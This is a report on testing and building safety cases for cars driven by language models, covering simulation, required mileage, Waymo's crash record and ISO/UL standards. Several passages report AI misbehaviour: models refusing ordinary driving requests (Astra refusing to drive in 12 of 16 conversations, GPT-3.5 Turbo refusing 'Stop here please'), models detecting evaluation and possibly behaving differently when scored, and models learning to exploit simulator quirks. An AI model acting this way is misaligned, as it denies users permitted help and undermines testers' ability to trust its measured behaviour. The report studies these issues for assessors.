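Engineers usually save time by covering every pair of values instead of every combination, which here takes only 25 well-chosen runs. These runs will find any failure caused by two conditions together, such as low sun and dark clothing. But they include only 25 of the 125 combinations of values for any three parameters, and some of the most important failures depend on three. A coverage figure such as "100 per cent" is therefore meaningless unless the developer states what it counts. Bench2Drive's 220 routes, for example,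 cover 44 kinds of scenario but average five routes for each.

A search can find failures faster. The software starts with a run in which the car narrowly avoids a collision, changes the scenario's values slightly and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to colliding. Because a language model may pass and then fail with the same values, the software has to run each set of values several times and look for where failures become frequent. The share of searched runs that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate on the road, because the search seeks out the worst conditions.

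### A pedestrian behind a parked car

In this scenario, the car passes a row of parked cars and a pedestrian steps out. The outcome depends mainly on the car's speed $v$, the delay $t$ before it brakes, and the sight distance $D$, which is how far the car is from the pedestrian's path when the pedestrian first becomes visible. If the car brakes at rate $a$ but cannot stop in time, it reaches the pedestrian's path at a speed of

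$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - vt)}.$$

If $vt$ is greater than $D$, the car covers the distance $D$ before it starts to brake. The table assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared and compares a half-second delay with Astra's median delay of 4.9 seconds.

| Speed | Delay | 10 m of sight | 20 m of sight | 40 m of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.5 s | Stops | Stops | Stops |
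| 10 km/h | 4.9 s | Hits at 10 km/h | Stops | Stops |
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 30 km/h | 4.9 s | Hits at 30 km/h | Hits at 30 km/h | Hits at 30 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 0.5 s | Hits at 44 km/h | Hits at 11 km/h | Stops |
| 50 km/h | 4.9 s | Hits at 50 km/h | Hits at 50 km/h | Hits at 50 km/h |

Most simulated runs should use values, such as speed and sight distance, close to the boundary between stopping in time and colliding, because small errors in perception or timing change the result there. A developer who tested only at 10 km/h with 40 metres of sight would get a perfect score but learn almost nothing, because the vehicle would stop in time despite such errors.

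The figures in the table apply to a pedestrian who stays in the car's path. At 30 km/h with 40 metres of sight, the car takes 4.8 seconds to arrive. In that time, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 6.7 metres and has probably left the lane. The simulator would then record no collision even if the model never braked. The test should therefore record when the car began to brake and how close it came to the pedestrian, and some of the simulated pedestrians should stop in the lane. Others should wait at the kerb, to check that the car doesn't brake for every pedestrian.

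If a model requests images, the test also has to randomize when the pedestrian appears relative to the last image. For Astra, this timing alone can change the delay from about 5 seconds to nearly 15, so a test that always used the same timing could make the same model look safe or dangerous, depending on the timing chosen.

### How far to trust a simulator

A scene reconstructed from a recorded drive looks most realistic near the recorded path, because farther away the simulator has to render surfaces that the cameras saw poorly or not at all. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one way to measure the effect, which is to replace only the software that generates the images and see whether the driving changes. This compares one simulator with another, and only real runs can show whether either is accurate.

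Roboticists have compared simulated results with results from real machines. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes two common checks: whether simulated and real success rates rise together, and whether the simulator ranks the systems correctly. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator ranked three robot-arm controllers correctly on both tasks tested, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. Three controllers have only six possible orders, so a correct ranking is modest evidence. A ranking is also not enough for a safety decision, which depends on the actual failure rate.

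The simulated car can also behave unlike a real one. When Gao and colleagues passed their model's plans directly to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes, because the controller responded by steering when a plan required more braking than the brakes could provide. It is more dangerous when the simulated car behaves better than the real one. The Corolla's speed overshoot and slow steering from rest would not appear in a simulator unless someone had measured them and built them in.

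Other road users are another weak point because, on the AlpaSim track that Gao and colleagues used, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. A driver who would have slowed down for the car keeps going. If the car stops in its lane and a recorded vehicle hits it from behind, the collision probably won't count as the model's fault. This type of simulation is therefore poorly suited to judging a slow model that fails mainly by blocking traffic.

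Many simulators can stop their clock until the model responds, which removes the delay from the test. DriveHierarchy's models control the car four times per simulated second. If Astra drove in a simulator that paused for each command at that rate, its 4.9-second delay would shrink to about a quarter of a second, and the test would omit about 65 metres of travel at 50 km/h. Ramabadran and colleagues point out that earlier tests on real robots, using vision-language models not tuned for the task, had the same flaw because the robot paused for every query. An assessor should ask whether the clock kept running, and accept only results that incorporate delays measured on the real system, including the longest.

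A model may be tested on scenes it was trained on. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that Bench2Drive's routes run through towns that models also see in training, and likens the benchmark to Level 4 driving inside a fixed area rather than a test in unfamiliar towns. In another benchmark, Odyssey, 68 of the 100 routes overlapped with Lao Siji's training recordings. Gao and colleagues could report that overlap because they knew what their model had trained on. Nobody outside the vendor can check for such overlap in a hosted general-purpose model, which may have trained on any public driving data.

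The AlpaSim challenge avoids this problem by keeping thousands of test scenes from ten countries private. But testing a hosted model means sending those scenes to its vendor, so an assessor should use fresh scenes each time or get a binding promise that the vendor will not keep them. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents AlpaGym, which developers can use to train a model through repeated driving in AlpaSim. This may well improve the model's driving, but a model can also learn to exploit a simulator's quirks, so its final test should take place outside that simulator.

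Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) reported that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Ramabadran and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the description of the task affected whether some models would drive. Their final prompt stated that the models would be evaluated on how far they got, and it called the driving tools a "sandbox". The results therefore show how the models drive when they have been told that they are being scored.

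A language model that recognizes a simulated test might drive more cautiously, or take more risks because nobody can get hurt. A conventional driving network may also respond differently to artificial images, but it has no concept of a test. An assessor can check a language model for this effect by comparing its commands on real camera frames with those on the simulator's versions of the same frames, and by repeating runs with and without any mention of evaluation. If the commands differ, the simulated results cannot stand in for real driving. Matching commands are reassuring only for the scenes and descriptions compared.

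### A repeat of DrivingBench that would count as evidence

Ramabadran and colleagues plan to run several independent trials per model and use harder courses. A repeat of their test would need further changes to count as closed-course evidence for a particular use.

| Element | September 2026 trial | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | One trial per model, with up to three attempts in one conversation | 60 runs per model, each in a new conversation with no second attempt |
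| Layouts | One | 20 that neither the model nor its developers have seen, with three runs on each |
| Order | All attempts by one model, then the next | Models alternate, so changes in light and the operator's practice affect them equally |
| Moving obstacles | None | A foam pedestrian and a soft dummy car, some of which stay out of the car's path |
| Delays | Mainly medians, timed from the previous tool call | Every delay from image capture to the car's response, with the slowest reported |
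| Failure | The operator brakes | The operator brakes, or the car leaves the lane between surveyed cones |
| Operator | The experimenters | An independent driver with written rules for when to brake |

If a model completes $n$ independent runs without a failure, its success rate is at least $0.05^{1/n}$ with 95 per cent confidence. For 60 runs, that is 95 per cent. But if the 60 runs consist of three on each of 20 layouts, they are not fully independent, because a layout that causes one failure will probably cause another. In the worst case, they count as only 20 independent runs, which lowers the figure to 86 per cent. New layouts therefore provide more evidence than repeats. Some should be mirror images of others, and the cone colours should change, because GPT-5.6 Sol relied on them.

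The obstacle runs should start at a speed at which the calculation predicts that the car will stop before reaching the dummy. With a delay of 15 seconds and visibility of 20 metres, that is about 1.3 metres per second. If the car hits the dummy at that speed, either the model failed to recognise it or the delay was longer than expected, and the recordings should show which. The speed can then increase in small steps up to the maximum for the intended use.

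Measuring the slowest delays takes more data than measuring the success rate. Astra sent 24 commands on its successful run, so 60 similar runs would produce about 1,440. A delay that occurs once in 1,000 commands would have a 24 per cent chance of never appearing in those runs. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 commands, or 125 runs. The experimenters should also cut the phone connection on purpose in some runs, since waiting for it to fail by chance could take months.

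Sixty runs of about five minutes each would take five hours of driving, plus the time to move the cones. Using Astra would cost only a few hundred dollars at September's prices. A perfect result would justify supervised trials in a place much like the course, such as the fenced depot, but not on public roads. Even after a perfect result, the true success rate could be 95 per cent, which on a 127-metre course would mean a failure about every 2.5 kilometres.

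## Calculating how many miles of driving would count as evidence

A car that passes every closed-course test could still fail every few miles on the road. Human drivers in the United States travel about 90 million miles for each road death. To show by driving alone that a system is no deadlier than human drivers, a developer has to drive it enough miles that a deadlier system would almost certainly have killed someone.

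### Deriving the distance

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of $R$ failures per mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without failing is $e^{-Rn}$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the true rate is below $R$, the tester needs a distance that a system failing at rate $R$ would survive by luck with a probability of only $1-C$:

$$e^{-Rn} = 1-C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{R}.$$

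To support a claimed failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, a car must drive without failure for about three times the average distance between failures that the rate implies.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The result is 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years.

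The official figures have changed little since then. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Estimates 4.3% Drop in First-Quarter Traffic Deaths* (2026) reports 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, though the rate is usually lowest at that time of year. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) reports 74 people injured per 100 million miles. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, counts 4.9 million injuries that needed medical attention in 2024, or about 149 per 100 million miles.

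| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 (Kalra and Paddock) | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Deaths, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Deaths, first quarter of 2026 | 0.99 | 303 million |
| Injuries, 2013 (Kalra and Paddock) | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Injuries, 2024 (NHTSA) | 74 | 4.0 million |
| Injuries, 2024 (National Safety Council) | 149 | 2.0 million |

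Showing that a vehicle matches a higher human death rate takes fewer miles, so a developer has a reason to prefer a higher rate as the benchmark. By state, the 2025 rate ranged from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island, which would require 637 million miles of driving, to 1.59 in New Mexico, which would require 188 million. The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent for components. At that level, 63 million miles would be enough for the overall 2025 death rate, while 99 per cent would require 419 million.

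A system exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing the required 272 million miles without a death. To have an 80 per cent chance, it would have to be about 13 times safer. After a single death, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to 431 million miles.

Estimating a death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a system is 20 per cent safer than people, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, and showing a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion. All these distances assume an unchanged system driving on the roads where it will operate, so after any software update the earlier miles may no longer count as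 evidence.

### What 427 metres can support

DrivingBench's eleven attempts covered 427 metres in total, with an average of one intervention every 43 metres. The average describes none of the four models well, since GPT-6 Astra had one intervention in 202 metres and GPT-5.6 Sol had one every 16 metres.

Astra's successful run covered 134.7 metres without a failure. Dividing that distance by 3 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 45 metres. Showing by the same method that Astra matches the human injury rate would take about 48 million such runs in a row.

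Even the figure of 45 metres is too generous, partly because it comes from a run chosen for its success. If every attempt had been equally likely to fail, at the average rate of one failure per 43 metres, any given attempt would have had a 4 per cent chance of lasting 134.7 metres, but the chance of at least one in eleven lasting that long would have been 38 per cent. Including Astra's failed first attempt brings its total to one failure in 202 metres, which weakens its bound slightly, to one failure per 43 metres.

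The calculation also treats every metre as equally dangerous, although the models nearly always failed at turns. Astra got through three turns on its successful run. If the turns are the real test, the sample size is three, and the 95 per cent bound on the chance of failing at a turn is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 63\%.$$

A model that failed at more than half of all turns could have produced the same run.

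The attempts were also not independent, because each model's attempts shared one conversation and one course. More attempts of the same kind would therefore add less evidence than the formula suggests. Sol failed at the same turn three times, and the second and third failures added little to what the first had shown.

### The price of 275 million miles

According to Ramabadran and colleagues, the successful run cost $7.74 in model fees and took 322 seconds. At that rate, driving 275 million miles would cost about $25 billion and take one car about 33,500 years of continuous driving.

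The $25 billion cost should fall quickly. Astra sent a command every 5.6 metres on average, at about 32 cents each. Cheaper models would lower the price of a command, and at higher speeds each command would cover more road. Driving faster would also save time, but at 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles still takes about 1,250 car-years, or 11 million hours with a safety driver at the brake. Once the cars reach that speed, finishing sooner on the same roads would require more cars.

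A better model would not reduce the 275 million miles required, because that figure depends only on the human death rate and the chosen confidence level. The figure would rise if human driving became safer. The miles would also have to be driven on the kinds of roads where the model will be used, because even a billion laps of an empty car park would not measure the risk of killing someone at a junction.

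### Waymo's record

Waymo has now driven almost that far, reporting 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 183 crashes against an expected 1,024. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95 per cent, or about 3 crashes against an expected 58.

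Those numbers are large enough to settle the comparison for injuries, because detecting a big difference takes far fewer miles than detecting a small one. But Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and at the national rate human drivers would cause only about three deaths over this distance, too few to compare death rates precisely.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, first in 2024 with results from 7.1 million miles and again in 2025 with results from 56.7 million. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the later study, which found 85 per cent fewer serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections. The current figures apply the same method to newer data.

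Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to drive hundreds of millions of miles before releasing a system to the public. Waymo's record does not contradict them, because most of its miles came from carrying passengers after release. At the time of an earlier update, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, a pace at which 275 million miles takes about 16 months. A developer can reach that pace only with a fleet already in service, so it must justify the release on other grounds.

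### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers have to estimate how often people would have crashed on its routes, because there is no record to look up. They start with state records of police-reported crashes and official traffic volumes in the counties where Waymo operates. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Then they weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because crashes are more common in dense districts.

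They also count each vehicle in a crash separately. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, once for each driver, although the police record one crash. A robotaxi that collides with a human driver likewise adds one to the robotaxi count. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a fleet's record with the number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

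Under-reporting distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, while a federal order requires Waymo to report every one. The researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
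|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The 90 per cent figure for San Francisco therefore depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the human rate there.

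### An outside check, and the objections

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the human figures unadjusted for under-reporting and instead excluded robotaxi incidents that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. After reading the written account of each incident, they judged 78 per cent too minor to report. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough to count, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent), and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower.

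Teoh and colleagues' human injury rates also provide a check on Waymo's benchmark. After adjustment for under-reporting, they almost exactly match Waymo's figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles. For San Francisco, the adjusted rate is about 1.9 per million miles, far below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71, probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where it drives. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would still be about 64 per cent lower than 1.9.

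The independent analysis relied on crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that it supplied, and no other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for such a study. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging from a written account whether someone would have called the police is subjective. In San Francisco they found only 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than human drivers', but that figure is based on about two Waymo crashes.

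Some objections concern how to interpret the crash figures. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's data include little or no driving in snow, and its benchmark does not adjust for time of day. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a system "safe". Waymo also uses a separate safety case to judge whether its system is safe enough.

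To match police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. This exclusion would matter much more for a language model. If a slow model stopped in its lane and two other drivers collided while avoiding it, this kind of comparison would miss that crash. An assessor of such a model should ask for a separate count of those crashes.

Together, the two studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do in the areas where the cars operate. This evidence does not extend to a general-purpose model. Teoh and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the vehicles they studied, and even another purpose-built system would need its own evidence.

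### What can stand in for crashes

Because crashes are rare, developers look for more frequent events to count. Estimating a rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 events, whatever the event is. At DrivingBench's rate of one intervention every 43 metres, 96 interventions would take about 4 kilometres of driving instead of 8.8 billion miles.

Interventions depend partly on the safety driver, so a developer can lower the count by telling drivers to wait longer before braking, which makes the test more dangerous while the result looks better. Testing on easier streets also lowers the count. The crash rate without a safety driver is roughly the intervention rate multiplied by the share of interventions that prevented a crash. That share is unknown, and it can change when the model is updated. If an update removes harmless hesitations but not failures to detect pedestrians, interventions fall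 sharply without a similar fall in the crash rate.

Software can count near misses even when no person intervenes. A common definition uses the time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A near miss occurs whenever this falls below, say, 2 seconds. But a threshold chosen for ordinary roads can flag safe driving at DrivingBench's low speeds. A car moving at 1.2 metres per second towards a kerb 2 metres away has a time to collision of 1.7 seconds, yet it can stop within about 12 centimetres of starting to brake.

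At road speed, a dangerous driver can have a low count. A model that never detects pedestrians would still pass most of them at a comfortable distance, because most pedestrians stay out of the road. The count also requires sensors that detect other road users in every direction, which the Corolla did not have.

Proving a low injury rate takes only about 4 million miles, but a developer can't safely infer a low death rate from it, because the ratio of deaths to injuries may differ from that of human drivers. About 1 injury crash in 18 is serious in Waymo's human benchmark, compared with about 1 in 61 in Waymo's own record. That difference favours Waymo, but a controller that usually drives gently and sometimes fails to brake at all could have few minor collisions and a high share of deadly ones.

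Simulating what would have happened without the intervention is more informative, and Kalra and Paddock describe developers doing this with their test records. DrivingBench's long commands make part of the simulation easy. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, never replaced a running command, so an engineer could trace the car's path to the end of the model's last command and see whether the car would have reached the island ahead.

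Whenever the model would have sent a new command in the simulation, the engineer has to query the same version of the model many times, because its answers vary. If 30 of 100 simulated continuations end in a collision, the intervention counts as 0.3 of a crash. The sum of these fractions is a better estimate of crashes than the raw number of interventions. The estimate is still affected by the simulator's errors, particularly about how other people would have reacted, and it can't be calculated once the vendor withdraws the model.

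### When every car makes the same mistake

Counting miles across a fleet assumes that cars fail independently of one another. This is roughly true of human drivers, because one person misreading a junction doesn't cause others to misread it. But cars that run the same model share its weaknesses, and if the model is hosted, they also share its servers and updates.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A fleet of 10,000 cars drives a million miles a day. On one day in a thousand, some unusual condition, such as a new type of road marking or a faulty update, leads to 100 deaths across the fleet. On every other day nobody dies. The average is 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. If the deaths were independent, such a fleet would have practically no chance of driving 275 million miles without one. But those miles take only 275 days, and the chance that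 the bad day does not fall among them is

$$0.999^{275} \approx 76\%.$$

Three times out of four, this fleet would pass.

An assessor should therefore ask how many different days, seasons, cities and software updates a record covers, as well as how many miles. A thousand cars running the same software in the same fog on the same evening are closer to one test than to a thousand. This problem also applies to Waymo's cars, which share software, but their record covers several years and five metropolitan areas.

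Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can fix every car, whereas human drivers each have to learn the lesson separately. To keep that advantage without the risk that one fault affects every car, a developer can release each update to a few cars first and give every car a fallback that does not depend on the model. A second language model provides less protection as a backup than it seems to. In DrivingBench, Ramabadran and colleagues found that all four models encountered the same line of cones and three of them, from three different companies, misread it.

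## Writing the safety case and keeping it valid when the model changes

A developer cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before release, so the decision to release must be based on a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) explains that a safety case has to be valid for a particular application. A case for a robotaxi in Phoenix does not cover the same car in snow, and it may not cover the car after its language model is replaced with a new version.

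### The parts of a safety case

A safety case might claim that a car brakes if it loses its connection to the model. The claim has to be specific enough to be proved false, so it should include how soon the car brakes and from what speed. The evidence would be recordings of tests in which engineers cut the connection. The argument is the reason those tests support the claim in untested situations. In this case, the reason might be that a timer in the car applies the brakes when a command expires, and the timer works without a connection.

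The argument also relies on assumptions, such as working brakes and dry ground. Finally, there are reasons why the claim might still be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, the connection might slow down instead of failing, and an old command might then arrive after the car has stopped and set it moving again. Engineers either answer a defeater with more evidence or record it as unresolved.

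Most claims are too broad to test directly, so engineers split them into sub-claims until each one is narrow enough to support with its own evidence. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which makes it easy to see which branches still need evidence.

### Five standards, and what a hosted model lacks

Five documents cover most of the work. The editions are those current in December 2026.

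| Standard | Edition | Main concern | What an unmodified hosted model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018; third edition in draft | Faults in electronics and software | A safety analysis by the supplier, and an agreement on who is responsible for what |
| ISO 21448 | 2022; working draft of a new edition | Hazards that arise when nothing is broken | A specification of the driving it should be able to do, with known limits |
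| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024; due for revision | AI in road vehicles | Driving requirements traced to training data |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | The whole safety case for a vehicle that nobody supervises | Access to the vendor's service, which counts as part of what is assessed |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025; due for revision | Level 3 and 4 driving systems, from design to operation | A fixed version whose changes the developer controls |

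GPT-5.6 Sol's third attempt in DrivingBench illustrates the different hazards that the first two standards cover. The car overshot the requested speed because of a flaw in its control software, which falls under ISO 26262. Sol also decided to go straight where the lane turned left, which could happen without any fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers that kind of hazard, which comes from a system's inadequate specification or performance. Its scope also includes communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions, so the standard still applies if the model runs on a remote server.

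ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* covers the supplier's role, including development split between companies, change management and the qualification of software components. National standards bodies began a 12-week ballot on its new draft on 14 October 2026, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027. The standard also allows a "proven in use" argument, based on a component's record in service. That record must come from comparable use. A model's billions of conversations would not qualify, because answering questions is not comparable to driving.

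ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI in the vehicle and its interactions with AI elsewhere, but it excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle. A company that runs its driving model on a vendor's servers could therefore argue that the model's development is out of scope. ISO allows the document to serve as a reference where no other guidance exists. An assessor should insist on using it this way, because the model can do the same harm wherever it runs.

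The data requirements are the hardest for such a model to meet. ISO sets out a life cycle in which developers analyse what could be unsafe about a data set, specify what it must contain, check it and maintain it. For a pedestrian detector, they might require images of people in dark clothing at dusk and confirm that the training set has enough of them. Someone using a hosted model can test how it performs at dusk but cannot trace that performance to its training data.

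Following these documents does not guarantee safety. ISO concedes that AI changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so it focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

None of the five documents fits DrivingBench. The first three apply to series-production vehicles, and UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the driving. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) provides a layered structure for a safety case and an annex on AI, but it does not cover safety during development, including testing. UL 4600 is the closest fit for an unoccupied car in a closed lot.

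### A worked case for an empty car in a closed lot

Suppose a company wants GPT-6 Astra to move a Corolla around a fenced lot with nobody in the car. The top claim of the safety case could be that Astra, driving this car in this lot at up to 3.5 metres per second in daylight and dry conditions, will injure someone less than once in 1,000 years of use. The company chooses this limit on the injury rate and has to defend it.

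| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What DrivingBench provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody is in the lot while the car can move | Tests of a gate switch that stops the car; a log of every entry | Nothing; the experimenters used an empty lot |
| 2. The car never exceeds 3.5 m/s | Measured speeds from many starts, and tests of a cut-off | A peak of 2.8 m/s in eleven attempts, with a known overshoot |
| 3. A separate system stops the car before it hits anything | Trials with foam pedestrians and deliberately wrong commands | Nothing; the safety driver did this job |
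| 4. The car stops, and stays stopped, if the model, connection or power fails | Tests that cut each one while the car is moving | Many commands that expired and braked the car |
| 5. The system in use is the one the company tested | A record of every version, checked before each start | Published prompts and code, but no means of fixing the model |

None of the sub-claims is that Astra drives well, but its skill still affects the risk. If the car covers 1 kilometre a day and Astra needs stopping once every 202 metres, as in DrivingBench, the separate system has to act about 1,800 times a year. Suppose that it fails once in 10,000 times, and that someone is in the car's path on one in 1,000 of those occasions. The expected number of injuries a year is then

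$$1{,}800 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.00018,$$

or one in about 5,500 years, which meets the claim. Sol needed stopping every 16 metres, which gives one injury in about 440 years. The same lot, fence and brakes would then fail to meet it.

The two failure rates are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the failures are unrelated, which is the most doubtful assumption. When the car gets stuck, an employee may walk into the lot to see what is wrong, so people are most likely to be near the car just after the model has failed. The gate switch therefore has to keep the car stopped until everyone has left the lot and someone outside has reset the switch.

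DrivingBench's records don't prove the second sub-claim. The software limits only the requested speed, and the car once reached 2.8 times the speed Sol had requested. If the overshoot is proportional to the requested speed, the highest safe request would be 1.25, but nobody has shown that it is proportional. In one calibration run, the car needed three times the usual acceleration command before it moved, which could make an overshoot worse. The company would also need a much lower cut-off than DrivingBench's, far enough below 3.5 to allow for the car's response time.

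The third sub-claim could fail in a similar way. DrivingBench's documentation gives the Corolla's steering ratio, the angle of the steering wheel relative to that of the road wheels, as 18 to 1, but Ramabadran and colleagues found that 13.9 to 1 fitted the measured path better. For a 30 per cent steering request, a safety system that relied on the documentation would predict a turning radius of about 50 metres when the true radius is about 40, and could approve a path that runs into a kerb.

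Having nobody in the car creates a new problem for the fourth sub-claim. openpilot is made for a car with a driver, who takes back control after some faults. Nobody can do that in an empty car, and a car with an automatic gearbox may creep forward once the brake is released. The Corolla also needed a person to press a button before it would move from rest. Removing the button also removes a safeguard, so the safety case has to state what replaces it.

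Evidence about the software is easier to obtain. All the code between the model's tool call and the car's controller comes to about 1,000 lines, few enough for an engineer to review line by line. That review matters because the experimenters relied heavily on Codex, Claude Code and Cursor for coding, so models of the kind under test helped write the software that limits them.

### The same case on a public street

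If the claim instead covered an ordinary street at 50 km/h, the first sub-claim would fail because the company cannot keep people off the street. If Astra still needed stopping only once every 202 metres, the separate system still failed once in 10,000 times, and one failure in ten injured someone, the car would injure a person about every 20,000 kilometres, or 12,500 miles. The US average is about 1.35 million miles per person injured, so even on these generous assumptions the car would be roughly 100 times worse.

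A speed limit can still be proved, but it protects people much less, since a car at 50 km/h has about 16 times the kinetic energy it has at 3.5 metres per second. The third sub-claim fails unless sensors and software that can recognise pedestrians and vehicles well ahead replace the simple short-range sensor. The fourth fails because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a crash. The fifth is still necessary, but must now hold for every car on every journey.

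The street also requires sub-claims, not needed for the lot, that the model obeys signals, gives way and responds before a hazard is too close. Astra is too slow to respond in time, and DrivingBench provides no evidence that it can obey signals or give way, because the course had no signals and no other traffic.

### Published cases and proposals

Self-driving companies have published the structure of their safety cases more readily than the evidence. Uber's self-driving unit released a framework after the fatal crash in Tempe. Aurora, the self-driving truck company that later bought the unit, published its own in 2021. Aurora's framework divides the top claim into five: that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). These publications let outsiders check whether a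 company has considered a subject, but not whether its evidence is good enough.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes SMIRK, a research system that uses machine learning to brake automatically for pedestrians. Its developers published a complete safety case. That case is a useful model for the lot, where a component like SMIRK would have to provide most of the protection.

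Yu and colleagues offer two safety-case templates for vision-language-action models that take instructions from passengers. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The second is useful because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. They apply both templates to the driving model SimLingo, only in simulation, in nine situations including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. The templates address only hazards that come from instructions, so they would not cover Sol crossing the cones after a reasonable instruction to follow the course.

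*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, addresses the problem of a hosted model more closely. It examines one hazard, delayed steering, and identifies two causes: the model responds too slowly, or it does not do what people intend. The researchers tested the voice-control system Talk2Drive with four language models, using 30 spoken requests for each.

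When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right-hand lane. The speech recogniser returned nothing, yet the system ordered a lane change to the left. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 103 seconds to answer. These models are old and the test was small, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. The researchers left the affected branches of their argument marked as incomplete, including the one for a safety monitor, because they could not establish how it would work.

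### What a change does to the evidence

A safety case describes one system, which with a hosted model includes the model, the prompt, the tools, the application and the software in the car. Several organisations can change parts of that system. Ramabadran and colleagues recorded exact versions of Claude Code and Codex, the latter a pre-release, but gave no version for Cursor.

Their development work shows how much a small change can matter. In one version of the prompt, they told Astra not to think or write anything after the signal to start, only to call the tools. Astra did not drive in any of 16 conversations with that instruction, and in 12 of them it refused before the signal came. Sol drove with the same instruction, so a developer who had tested the new wording only on Sol would have concluded it was harmless.

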